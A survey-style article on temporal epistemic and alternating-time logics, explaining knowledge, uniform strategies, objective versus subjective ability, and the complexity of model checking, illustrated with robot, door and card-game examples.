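# Strategy quantification in temporal epistemic logic: verifying what agents know and can enforce in multi-agent systems

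## Background: systems, knowledge, strategies and model checking

Logics of knowledge, time and strategy are formal languages for expressing what outcomes agents in a shared system can guarantee with the information they have, and whether they know they can. An agent is anything that observes part of the system and chooses actions, such as a person, a program, a network node or a robot. For example, the designer of a cryptographic protocol wants the receiver to be able to obtain a message whatever the network does, and wants an eavesdropper never to learn it. The first requirement concerns ability and the second concerns knowledge, so proving that a protocol meets both requires a language that can express both.

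Logics of knowledge and logics of strategy developed separately. Temporal epistemic logic, which dates from the 1980s, describes how agents' knowledge changes as a system runs, but it has no operator for what an agent could bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), introduced in 1997, has such an operator, but in its basic form it assumes that every agent can see the full state of the system. In *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) added knowledge operators to ATL to form alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL).

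### Environments and observations

The starting point is a finite model of the system, which Huang and van der Meyden (2014) call an environment in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*. It has a set S of states, some of them initial, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step all agents act at once. Their combined choice is a joint action, and a transition relation gives the states to which each joint action can lead. Each agent i has an observation function O_i, which maps a state to what i sees in it. A labelling lists the basic facts, or atomic propositions, that are true in each state. In every state, each joint action leads to at least one next state, and possibly several, which allows for chance.

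Current definitions differ in small ways. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) lets the legal actions vary from state to state, but requires an agent to have the same legal actions in any two states that look the same to it. Otherwise, the agent could tell the states apart by their legal actions.

A small example, from Bulling, Dix and Jamroga's *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, will serve for most of what follows. Two robots stand on opposite sides of a carriage on a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. Each robot can push or wait. They are equally strong, so if both push or both wait, the carriage stays put. If only one pushes, the carriage moves one place in that robot's direction. Robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor and robot 2 feels only its texture. (The particular colours and textures in the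 table are arbitrary; what counts is which of them coincide.)

| Position | Robot 1 observes | Robot 2 observes | Next, if only robot 1 pushes | Next, if only robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | rough | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | blue | rough | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | red | smooth | 0 | 1 |

When an environment runs, it produces a sequence of global states. A global state describes the whole system at one moment. It consists of the state of the environment and a local state for each agent, which is the part of the description available to that agent. In the simplest case, the local state is the agent's current observation, so robot 1's local state is just "red" or "blue". The main alternative is perfect recall, where the local state is the whole sequence of the agent's observations so far. A run r is an infinite sequence of global states, and r(m) is the global state at time m. A point is a pair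 (r, m), which represents run r at time m. An interpreted system is a set of runs with a labelling that fixes which propositions hold at which points, and it is the standard kind of model for temporal epistemic logic.

### Knowledge

Write r_i(m) for agent i's local state at the point (r, m). Two points are indistinguishable for i when the local states are equal:

(r, m) ∼_i (r′, m′) if and only if r_i(m) = r′_i(m′).

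The formula K_iφ, read "agent i knows φ", is true at a point when φ is true at every point that i cannot distinguish from it. Suppose the carriage is at position 0 and the robots have no memory. Robot 1 sees red, which it would also see at position 2, so it knows that the carriage is not at position 1 but does not know that it is at position 0. Robot 2 feels a rough floor, which it would also feel at position 1, so it knows only that the carriage is not at position 2.

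The definition does not require m and m′ to be equal, so an agent whose local state is just its current observation cannot tell an early visit to position 0 from a late one unless its observation includes the time.

Because ∼_i is an equivalence relation, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent always knows whether it knows a given thing. It also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so anyone who knows what a prime number is knows of every number whether it is prime. No real reasoner can do this, so K_i is best read as a statement about what follows from an agent's information, whether or not the agent could work it out in practice. The difference is large in cryptography, where an eavesdropper who holds a ciphertext that only one message could have produced counts as knowing the message, even if decryption would take longer than the age of the universe.

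A group G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_Gφ, when its members could deduce φ by pooling their information. Formally, φ must hold at every point that no member of G can rule out, so the relation for D_G is the intersection of the members' relations. When the carriage is at 0, "red" and "rough" together leave only position 0, so the two robots have distributed knowledge of the position, although neither knows it alone.

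Common knowledge, C_Gφ, is much more demanding. Everyone in G must know φ, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Equivalently, φ must hold at every point reachable by a chain of steps, each between two points that some member of G cannot tell apart. When the carriage is at position 2, both robots know that it is not at position 1. But robot 1 thinks it may be at 0, and if it were at 0, robot 2 would think it might be at 1. So robot 1 does not know that robot 2 knows that the carriage is not at 1, and it is therefore not common knowledge that the carriage is not at 1.

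### Time

Four operators describe how facts change along a run. ○φ means that φ holds at the next moment. ◇φ means that φ holds now or at some later moment, and □φ means that φ holds now and at every later moment. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds now or at some later moment, and that φ holds at every moment from now until just before then. Only ○ and U need separate definitions, since ◇φ is equivalent to "true U φ" and □φ to ¬◇¬φ. Knowledge operators can be combined freely with these. For example, □(sent → ◇K_b sent) means that whenever someone has sent a message, agent b eventually knows that it was sent.

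Temporal logics differ in how they treat alternative futures. In linear-time temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. LTL therefore cannot express that something is merely possible. Branching-time logics represent the future as a tree, with one past behind each moment and many paths ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, Saul Kripke suggested this representation in a 1958 letter to Arthur Prior, the philosopher who founded modern temporal logic. These logics add the path quantifiers A ("on all paths from here") and E ("on some path from here"). In the terms of the previous section, Aφ is true at (r, m) when φ is true at (r′, m) for every run r′ that agrees with r up to time m. With the carriage at 0, E◇pos1 is true, since the carriage may reach position 1, and A◇pos1 is false, since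 the robots may both wait forever.

The two main branching-time logics are CTL (computation tree logic) and CTL\*. In CTL, every temporal operator must directly follow a path quantifier. CTL\* drops this restriction, so it contains both CTL and LTL. The restriction limits what CTL can express. Consider a machine that idles in a state where p is true, and that may at any moment pass through one state where p is false into a final state where p stays true forever. On every run p eventually becomes permanent, so the CTL\* formula A◇□p holds. The nearest CTL formula, A◇A□p, fails because on the run that idles forever, the machine can always still move to the state where p is false. However, model checking is faster for CTL than for CTL\*, as discussed below.

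### Ability when agents see everything

In a logic like CTL, the quantifiers A and E can express only that something will inevitably happen or that it possibly may, as van der Hoek and Wooldridge point out. Neither captures what one agent can ensure. They are adequate for a closed system, whose behaviour depends on nothing outside it, but not for a component whose environment also makes choices. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), replaced A and E with a new quantifier. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group G have a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the others do.

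They explain ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ as a game between a protagonist and an antagonist. In each round, the protagonist picks an action for every agent in G, then the antagonist picks one for every other agent, and the joint action determines the next state. The protagonist wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies φ. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ is true at a state when the protagonist has a winning strategy from there. The old quantifiers A and E are the extreme cases. When G is empty, the antagonist controls every agent and ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ amounts to A. When G contains all agents, it amounts to E.

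A specification that Alur and colleagues take from the verification of a shared-memory protocol shows the difference. It says that no processor a should ever be permanently denied access to a memory cell. Engineers had written this in CTL as A□(E◇read ∧ E◇write), which requires only that a could always get access if all the processors cooperated. The ATL version, A□(⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇write), requires that a can always get access whatever the other processors do.

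Their model of a railway crossing illustrates the same point with two agents, a train and a controller. A train outside the gate may request entry, and the controller may grant, deny or delay the request. A train with permission may enter or give the permission up. In the initial state, the controller can keep the train out forever and the train cannot get in on its own, but the two together can get it in. Once the controller has granted the request, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩○in_gate is true.

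When the carriage is at position 0 and the robots can see its position, robot 1 cannot force a visit to position 1, because robot 2 can always match its action and hold the carriage still. But robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting when it is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬pos1 is true. One side's inability to ensure an outcome does not imply that the other side can prevent it. For example, robot 1 cannot ensure that the carriage stays at 0 for the next step, and robot 2 cannot ensure that it moves, because each outcome depends on whether their choices match.

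ATL keeps CTL's restriction that each temporal operator stands directly behind a quantifier. ATL\* lifts it and allows any LTL condition as the goal.

### Strategies and the limits on them

If robot 1 sees only colours, it cannot carry out its plan for avoiding position 1. The plan requires it to wait at one of positions 0 and 2 and push at the other, but both positions are red. A condition called uniformity rules out such plans, and most of the later logics depend on it.

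In Huang and van der Meyden's definition, a strategy for agent i is a function α_i that assigns to each state a nonempty set of i's actions, the ones it may take there. The strategy is deterministic if each set has exactly one member. It is uniform if, for all states s and t,

O_i(s) = O_i(t) implies α_i(s) = α_i(t).

Such strategies are memoryless, because the choice depends only on the current state. A perfect-recall strategy maps whole histories to actions. It is uniform if it assigns the same action to any two histories of equal length that look the same to the agent at every step.

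With uniform strategies, robot 1 can no longer guarantee that the carriage, starting from position 0, avoids position 1. A uniform memoryless strategy must choose the same action at both red positions. If robot 1 waits on red, robot 2 can push the carriage from 0 to 2 and then to 1. If robot 1 pushes on red, robot 2 can wait, and the carriage reaches 1 in one step. Memory does not help here, since every history that has so far avoided position 1 is an unbroken series of reds. In other situations memory does add information. For example, if robot 1 saw blue in the previous step, pushed, and now sees red, the carriage must be at 2.

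For a group, the usual requirement is that each member's strategy be uniform with respect to that member's own observations. The robots may have distributed knowledge of the position, but they cannot act on it without communicating. Each robot has two possible observations and two actions, so it has four deterministic uniform memoryless strategies, and the pair has sixteen. If the robots shared their observations before each move, they could tell all three positions apart, and the pair would have sixty-four such strategies.

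The effect grows quickly with size. An agent with 10 states, 5 distinct observations and 2 actions in every state has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic memoryless strategies, since it picks one of two actions in each state. Only 2⁵ = 32 of these are uniform, because a uniform strategy picks one action for each observation. If strategies may be nondeterministic, each choice is among three nonempty sets of actions, and the numbers become 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and 3⁵ = 243. With perfect recall there are infinitely many strategies. Over the first three moments, the agent might have seen any of 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sequences of observations, if all of them can occur, which gives 2¹⁵⁵ deterministic plans for those moments.

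### Model checking

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula holds in a model. Unlike testing, which samples runs, it covers all of them, including the infinite ones. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field. By then, industry was using model checking tools for hardware and software.

With perfect information, the ATL algorithm finds where ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬pos1 holds by starting with the states where the carriage is not at position 1, namely 0 and 2. It then removes any state from which robot 1 cannot force the next state to be in the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Robot 1 can stay in the set by waiting at 0 and by pushing at 2, so no state is removed and the answer is {0, 2}. For ◇, the algorithm starts with the goal states and keeps adding states from which the group can force the next state to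 be in the set. Model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, as it does for CTL. The actions the algorithm finds form a memoryless strategy, which is why memory makes no difference to the truth of ATL formulas when agents see the whole state.

The algorithm settles each state separately. We can't find uniform strategies this way, because the choice at position 0 also fixes the choice at position 2. Finding a good uniform strategy may therefore be harder than finding a good strategy in general, even though there are far fewer uniform strategies to consider. The obvious method is to test each complete uniform strategy in turn.

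LTL needs a different technique. The model checker translates the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs violating the formula, combines this automaton with the model, and looks for a run that both allow. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but the running time is linear in the size of the model. Formulas tend to be short and models large, so the exponential growth is less of a problem in practice.

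All such figures depend on how one measures the model. The usual measure is the number of transitions, which Alur and colleagues note can exceed the square of the number of states when there are several agents. The carriage has 3 states and 12 transitions; with ten agents and two actions each, 3 states would have at least 3,072 transitions. More seriously, practical tools rarely receive a list of states. They read a description in terms of variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables can describe 1,048,576 states. In the terminology of He and colleagues, a list of states is an explicit model and a description by variables is a succinct one. A memoryless strategy is a table no longer than the list of states, so it is small compared with an explicit model but may be exponentially larger than a succinct one.

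Complexity classes group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and "exponential" means bounded by 2 raised to such a power. Each class in the table, down to EXPSPACE, contains the ones above it.

| Class | Problems that an algorithm can solve |
|---|---|
| P | in polynomial time |
| NP | in polynomial time, given a lucky guess: every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check |
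| Δ2P | in polynomial time with an NP oracle, a helper that answers any NP question in one step |
| PSPACE | with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| NEXP | as for NP, but with a guess of exponential length and exponential time to check it |
| P^NEXP | in polynomial time with an oracle for NEXP questions |
| AEXP(poly) | in exponential time, with guesses that switch between "there is" and "for all" polynomially many times |
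| EXPSPACE | with an exponential amount of memory |
| Undecidable | never: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Model checking is P-complete for CTL and for ATL with perfect information, and PSPACE-complete for LTL and CTL\*. Adding knowledge operators can make model checking much harder, even without strategies. Bollig and Függer (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, study agents with perfect recall who reason about what may have happened earlier in a run, as an observer does when diagnosing a fault or trying to uncover a secret. Model checking for their logic is EXPSPACE-complete even when nested knowledge operators must all refer to the same agent.

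The classes with oracles and alternation reflect different ways of searching for strategies. *I Would If I Could* (2026) outlines the natural procedure for a formula with several claims, some nested, of the form "this group has a uniform memoryless strategy for that goal". The procedure starts with the innermost claim, guesses a strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy never uses, and runs the CTL algorithm on what is left. It then moves outwards and repeats. Each guess is an NP question, the number of guesses grows in proportion to the size of the formula, and later guesses depend on earlier answers, which is the pattern of Δ2P. AEXP(poly) fits formulas that open with "there is a strategy x such that for every strategy y there is a strategy z" and so on, over a succinct model. Checking such a formula is like a game in which two players take turns writing out strategies, each an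 exponentially long table, and a referee then has exponential time to decide who has won.

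## Knowledge added to alternating-time temporal logic, 2002–2004

*Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002) introduced ATEL, which adds knowledge operators and indistinguishability relations to ATL and leaves the rest unchanged. ATEL can express plans to inform someone or to keep a secret, and checking its formulas takes polynomial time, as in ATL. But it also attributes abilities to agents that they could not exercise with the information they have. Both results follow from the fact that a strategy in ATEL can depend on information the agent does not have.

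### Syntax and semantics

The formulas of ATEL follow this grammar, where p is an atomic proposition and E_Gφ means that everyone in G knows φ:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○φ | ⟨⟨G⟩⟩□φ | ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ U φ | K_iφ | E_Gφ | C_Gφ

A model has a set of states, a relation ∼_i on states for each agent, and a list of the choices open to each agent in each state. A choice is a set of states, and an agent who makes it ensures that the next state is in that set. Choices have no names such as "push" or "wait". Once every agent has chosen, the chosen sets must have exactly one state in common, and the system moves there.

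A strategy for agent i is a function f_i that maps each finite sequence of states, the history so far, to one of i's choices in the last state. If F_G contains one strategy for each member of G, then out(q, F_G) is the set of infinite sequences of states that can occur from state q when G follows F_G. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○φ is true at q if there is an F_G such that ○φ holds on every sequence in out(q, F_G), and the clauses for □ and U have the same form. The clause for K_i is the usual one, with states in place of points.

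The clauses for ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ come from ATL and the one for K_i comes from epistemic logic, and they do not fit together well. Whether K_iφ is true depends only on how the current state looks to i, but the function f_i takes the complete sequence of global states as input. An agent can therefore base its choice on things it cannot see and on past events it has no record of.

### Plans, preconditions and secrets

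Van der Hoek and Wooldridge first offered ATEL as a planning tool. Other researchers had already treated planning as model checking. They described the domain as a model, wrote "the goal is reachable" as a formula, and extracted the plan from whatever made the formula true. ATEL extends this to teams and to goals about knowledge. If Alice wants Bob to know the combination of a safe, the planner checks ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩◇K_Bob φ, where φ states the combination. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge call the strategies that make such formulas true "strong plans" because these strategies specify what an agent should do after any course of events.

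Their longer paper of 2003 has many more examples, among them these:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K_aφ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇K_aK_bφ | If a knows φ, a can make sure that b comes to know it, and that a knows this |
| K_aφ ∧ ¬K_bφ ∧ ¬K_cφ ∧ ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩○(K_aφ ∧ K_bφ ∧ ¬K_cφ) | Only a knows φ, and a and b can pass it to b in one step without c learning it |
| D_Gφ → ⟨⟨G⟩⟩◇E_Gφ | What the members of G know between them, they can turn into something each of them knows |

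Decryption is modelled similarly. If agent a has received a message encrypted with a key, and knows that a and b share this key, then a has a strategy for knowing at the next moment that b sent the message. Decrypting is thus an action that takes time, and the agent learns the content only afterwards.

Knowledge preconditions were harder to formalize. To express that one must know the combination to open a safe, Van der Hoek and Wooldridge prefer ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○open → K_a(c = s), where c is the combination and s its value. This requires agent a to know the combination only when a can open the safe in the next step. They reject ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇open → K_a(c = s) as too strong, because a person who can find out the combination tomorrow can eventually open the safe without knowing it today.

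This version has its own difficulty if a can dial any combination. One of a's choices is then to dial the correct one, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○open is true whatever a knows. The precondition is therefore false for any agent who doesn't know the combination. For such an agent, it can be true only if the model leaves out the choice of dialling the correct combination. Although the logic can state that ability requires knowledge, its own notion of ability doesn't include that requirement.

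Van der Hoek and Wooldridge tried the logic out on two trains that share a narrow tunnel, with a controller that sets the lights at either end. They used Mocha, a model checker for ATL that had no knowledge operators, so they translated "in local state s, train a knows φ" into "φ is true in every reachable state where a's local state is s". They found that a train knows the other train is outside the tunnel exactly when it is inside the tunnel itself. Only all three agents together can bring a train to know this, because no smaller group can guarantee that the train enters the tunnel.

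For a goal of the form ⟨⟨G⟩⟩◇K_aφ, their translation tests whether G can force a into one particular local state that carries the information φ. This test is stricter than the formula, since G might be able to force a into one of two informative local states without controlling which. The difference doesn't matter in the train example, because "in the tunnel" is the only informative local state. A more practical limitation is that Mocha reported whether a strategy existed but did not produce it, so a planner could not have used it to obtain the plan.

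### Why model checking stayed polynomial

The ATEL algorithm works from the innermost subformula outwards and computes the set of states where each one is true. For ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ formulas it runs the loops of the ATL algorithm unchanged. For K_iφ it takes the states where φ is true and keeps those whose lookalikes for i are all in that set. Common knowledge also requires finding chains of lookalikes, which a standard method does in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Every step takes polynomial time, and model checking is already P-complete for ATL, so it is P-complete for ATEL too.

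The algorithm uses the relations ∼_i only to evaluate the knowledge operators, and the agents' choices only to evaluate ⟨⟨G⟩⟩. It never has to compare what an agent does in two states that look the same to that agent.

### The two-press door

Geert Jonker, Wojciech Jamroga and Pierre-Yves Schobbens objected to this separation in work from 2003 and 2004. A small example shows the problem. An agent i stands before a door with two buttons, 0 and 1. In state a, pressing 0 leads to state b, where pressing 1 opens the door. Any other press locks the door permanently. Agent i cannot tell states a and b apart.

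| State | Press 0 | Press 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | locked |
| b | locked | open |

In ATEL, ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇open is true at a, because the strategy "press 0 in a and 1 in b" opens the door. But an agent without memory can't follow this strategy, because it never knows which of the two states it is in. It has only two deterministic uniform strategies. Always pressing 0 leads from a to b and then locks the door, and always pressing 1 locks the door at once. Allowing nondeterministic strategies doesn't help, since a strategy that permits both buttons permits the wrong one.

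With perfect recall, the agent can open the door from a by pressing 0 first and 1 second. This strategy is uniform because the agent can tell whether it has seen one observation or two, even though both observations are the same. The strategy depends on starting in a, because from b the first press would lock the door.

Adding a knowledge operator to the formula does not reveal the problem. In ATEL, ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇open is also true at b, so K_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇open is true at a. ATEL therefore counts the agent without memory as knowing that it can open the door.

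*Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Jamroga, 2003) makes the point with a card game. The deck has three cards: the ace beats the king, the king beats the queen and the queen beats the ace. Two players get one card each, and the first player may then keep their card or trade it for the one left over. With an ace, the first player should keep it against a king and trade it against a queen, but the opponent's card is hidden. Yet it is true in ATEL, before the deal, that the first player can guarantee a win and knows it. In fact, any rule that fixes whether to keep or trade each card wins on exactly three of the six possible deals. Memory does not help, since the player has seen nothing that shows which of the other two cards the opponent holds.

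In their 2003 paper, van der Hoek and Wooldridge call it reasonable that rational agents should choose on the basis of their knowledge, and they state two conditions for this. An agent must have the same choices in any two states that it cannot tell apart. If two histories differ only in their last states, and the agent cannot tell those states apart, its strategy must also make the same choice after both. But van der Hoek and Wooldridge do not build these conditions into the clauses for ⟨⟨G⟩⟩. They remark that the second seems to have no counterpart in the language, since ATEL can express that an agent can bring something about but not that it will.

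The conditions would not have worked as stated, because choices in their models are sets of resulting states. The choices at a are {b} and {locked}, and those at b are {open} and {locked}. Both states have the same buttons but different sets of choices, so the first condition excludes the door as a model. The second condition is also weaker than uniformity because it compares only histories with identical pasts, which lets an agent react to a hidden difference that arose several steps earlier.

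Jamroga's remedy was to name actions, as the latest version of ATL already did, and to allow only uniform perfect-recall strategies. He showed that names are useful even when nothing is hidden from the agents. Take a variable x with value 0, a server that can either hold the value or let a client set it, and a client that can ask for 0 or 1. Suppose the model has one state for each value. Since the server can hold x at 0, each of the client's choices must include the state x = 0. For x to become 1, the client must then have the choice {x = 0, x = 1}, which leaves it to the server to pick 1. The model therefore gives the server an unintended power to set x to 1. Adding states avoids this, but a designer who wants to verify a system should not have to work out which states to add.

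The fault in ATEL does not invalidate negative results. If an eavesdropper e has no strategy for learning a message m even when it can react to the full state, it has none that relies only on its observations, so a proof of ¬⟨⟨e⟩⟩◇K_e m stands. A proof that the receiver can obtain the message is less reliable, because it may depend on a strategy that the receiver cannot carry out.

### Why the step-by-step algorithm fails

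Replacing ATEL's strategies with uniform ones is easy as a matter of definition. Its effect on the algorithm is more serious. The ATL and ATEL algorithms both depend on an equivalence known as a fixpoint characterisation:

⟨⟨G⟩⟩◇φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○⟨⟨G⟩⟩◇φ

A group can eventually reach φ if φ is already true, or if the group can move in one step to a state from which it can eventually reach φ. This principle is valid with perfect information because the group can follow its first move with whatever plan works from the next state.

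For the door, the algorithm starts with the set {open}. It adds b, from which pressing 1 leads into the set, and then a, from which pressing 0 leads to b, giving {a, b, open}. If ability at a state means that one strategy works from that state, the correct answer for uniform memoryless strategies is {b, open}. At b, "always press 1" opens the door, so ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇open is true there. Pressing 0 at a leads to b, so ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇open is true at a, but ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇open is false there. Each ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ in the longer formula introduces its own strategy, "press 0" for the outer one and "press 1" for the inner, and no uniform memoryless strategy combines them. The algorithm wrongly adds a because it does not record that b belongs in the set only if the agent presses 1.

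Perfect recall restores the equivalence for the door but not for the card game. After any deal, either "keep" or "trade" wins, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇win is true in each of the six states that can follow the deal. It is therefore certain before the deal that the first player will have a winning strategy one step later. Yet the player has no winning strategy before the deal, because the right action depends on a card it will not see. Jamroga pointed out this oddity in his own proposal.

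The opposite direction can fail too, if ability requires a strategy that works from every state the agent considers possible. In *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus*, Bulling and Jamroga give the example of a married man drinking in a pub. He knows that he will finish his drinks and go home to his wife. But the drink will cloud his memory, and on the way he will think it possible that she has left him. So he now has a strategy for getting back to her, but after one step he will no longer have one in this sense, although nothing has gone wrong. They conclude that such logics tacitly assume that agents remember the strategy they are following even if they forget everything else. An agent that had to work out its strategy again at each step might fail to find it.

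Without the equivalence, model checking for uniform memoryless strategies is Δ2P-complete instead of P-complete. Jamroga and Dix first disputed this result, then confirmed it in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*.

### Schobbens's four kinds of strategy

ATEL's critics still had to decide how much an agent may remember. Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, treated information and memory as separate questions. Later authors adopted his labels: I for perfect information, i for imperfect information, R for perfect recall, and r for imperfect recall.

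| Logic | A strategy assigns an action to each | Can i open the door from a? |
|---|---|---|
| ATL_IR | history of states | yes |
| ATL_Ir | state | yes |
| ATL_iR | history of observations | yes |
| ATL_ir | observation | no |

ATEL's ability operator belongs in the first row. The first two rows make the same ATL formulas true, but Bulling and Jamroga (2013) proved in *Comparing variants of strategic ability* that most of the variants differ in which formulas are valid, meaning true in every state of every model. Changing what agents can see or remember therefore usually changes the general laws of ability, including the fixpoint laws that most model checking algorithms rely on.

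Schobbens recommended a logic in which each agent has a given memory. He called it a rather realistic compromise of reasonable complexity, whereas model checking is undecidable for most models that combine imperfect information with perfect recall. Although strategies in ATL_ir have no recall, a designer can put memory into the states, so the logic rules out only memory that the designer has not provided. For example, if the agent at the door can observe a bit that is 0 before its first press and 1 afterwards, then "press the button that matches the bit" is a uniform memoryless strategy that opens the door from a.

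Van der Hoek and Wooldridge took ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ to mean that a plan exists in the model, and the specifier had to add any requirement about the agents' knowledge as a separate formula. Jamroga argued that this captures only what a group "may happen to bring about", while ATL was meant to express what the group can enforce. He held that the agents must be able to carry out the plan with the information they have, and that a semantics that ignores this changes the meaning of the operator.

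Van der Hoek soon accepted much of this. In a 2004 paper, he and Jamroga wrote that one must define the allowable strategies with some caution under uncertainty. They also found that requiring uniform strategies does not solve every problem. Once the cards are dealt and the first player holds an ace against a king, "always keep" is a uniform winning strategy, but the player has no way of knowing to choose it.

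## Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one, from 2003

Uniformity requires an agent to act the same way in states it cannot tell apart, but it does not ensure that the agent knows which uniform strategy to follow. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this in *Constructive Knowledge* with a robber in a bank vault. A simpler example is a door with a one-digit code. Someone sets the code to 0 or 1, and agent i has to press a button without seeing which was chosen. The right button opens the door, and the wrong one locks it permanently.

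| State | Code | Press 0 | Press 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | 0 | open | locked |
| c1 | 1 | locked | open |

"Always press 0" is a uniform strategy that opens the door from c0, and "Always press 1" is one that opens it from c1. So ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○open is true in both states, even if only uniform strategies are allowed, and therefore so is K_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩○open. The agent knows that it has a winning strategy but not which one it is, so it can only guess.

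### Two orders of quantifiers

Let α range over i's uniform memoryless strategies, and let out(t, α) be the set of runs from state t that α allows. "In state s, agent i knows that it has a strategy for φ" then has two readings:

- De dicto: for every t with t ∼_i s there is an α such that φ holds on every run in out(t, α).
- De re: there is an α such that for every t with t ∼_i s, φ holds on every run in out(t, α).

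The terms de dicto and de re come from the philosophy of language, where they separate knowing that somebody is a spy (de dicto) from knowing of a particular person that they are one (de re). Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, writes these as K∃x and ∃xK, and points out that adding a knowledge operator to ATL yields only K∃x. At the coded door, only the de dicto reading is true.

Jamroga and Ågotnes rank four kinds of ability by strength. Each implies the ones below it in the table, and variations on the door example show that no implication can be reversed.

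| What the agent has | A door where it has nothing stronger |
|---|---|
| A uniform strategy that it knows to work (de re) | The code is on display |
| Knowledge that some uniform strategy works (de dicto) | The code is hidden |
| A uniform strategy that works from the actual state | The code is hidden, and for all i knows the keypad is dead |
| A function from states to actions that works | Nobody has set the code yet |

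In the last row, the goal is ◇open and the function is "wait, then press whatever the code turns out to be". ATEL's ability operator expresses only this weakest kind.

Later authors usually distinguish objective from subjective ability. Agent i has objective ability for φ at s if some uniform α makes φ true on every run in out(s, α). It has subjective ability if a single uniform α makes φ true on every run in out(t, α) for every t with t ∼_i s. For a single agent, subjective ability means knowing a strategy de re, and K_i applied to objective ability gives the de dicto reading. *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games* associates the objective view with an observer outside the game who asks what the players can in fact do.

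The choice between objective and subjective ability affects some of the puzzles about uniform strategies. Agent i objectively gains a strategy for opening the coded door just by waiting for someone to set the code, as the card player did from the deal, but subjectively has none before or after the code is set. At the two-press door, a memoryless agent has objective ability in state b but subjective ability in neither a nor b.

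The right notion for a specification depends on who has to find the strategy. If a designer knows the initial state and installs the program, objective ability is enough. A customer who must open a safe unaided needs subjective ability. Showing that a thief lacks objective ability would give a stronger guarantee than showing that the thief lacks subjective ability, since it would also rule out lucky guesses. No safe with a keypad can meet that standard, because one of the codes is correct and typing it is a uniform strategy. Both notions remain in use. He and colleagues treat them as alternative semantics for ATL_ir and analyse each separately.

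### What it takes for a group to know a strategy

Suppose one person can see the code but can't reach the keypad, and the person at the keypad can't see the code. Between them they know which button to press, but the one who has to press it does not. In *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, Farestam and Gurov (2025) study an extreme case in which one agent acts without any information about the state, while the other sees the state perfectly but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. Farestam and Gurov prove that the two agents can never have common knowledge of the current state.

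A definition of subjective ability for a group must therefore fix whose uncertainty the strategy has to withstand, and how the members' uncertainties combine. Jamroga and van der Hoek left both open in 2004 by introducing an operator with extra parameters, ⟨⟨G⟩⟩_X(H) φ, which means that group G has a strategy for φ that group H knows to work. It is true at s if there is a uniform joint strategy α for G such that φ holds on every run in out(t, α), for every t with s ∼_H^X t. The letter X stands for one of three relations:

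- s ∼_H^D t if no member of H can tell s from t, so H would know by pooling its information that the strategy works;
- s ∼_H^E t if at least one member of H cannot tell them apart, so everyone in H knows that it works;
- s ∼_H^C t if a chain of such steps leads from s to t, so it is common knowledge in H that it works.

Each relation contains the one above it. So if it is common knowledge that a strategy works, then everyone knows that it works, and if everyone knows that it works, then the group could find it by pooling what its members know.

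A card game from Jamroga and Ågotnes shows how the three differ. Two robots, a and b, play as a team. The deck again consists of an ace, a king and a queen, and each robot sees only its own card. Robot a may keep its card or trade it for the one left over. At the same time, robot b may keep the usual ranking, with the ace highest and the queen lowest, or change it so that the queen beats the ace. The robots win if a ends up with the better card.

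One joint strategy covers most deals. Robot a keeps an ace and trades a king, and robot b changes the ranking exactly when it holds the ace. But if a has the queen, it must keep the card when b has the ace and trade it when b has the king. Robot a cannot see b's card, so no uniform strategy wins on both of these deals. If either one is left out, some uniform strategy wins on all the rest.

| Cards of a and b | Known by pooling | Both know | Both know that both know | Common knowledge |
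|---|---|---|---|---|
| ace–queen, king–queen | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ace–king, king–ace | yes | yes | no | no |
| queen–ace, queen–king | yes | no | no | no |

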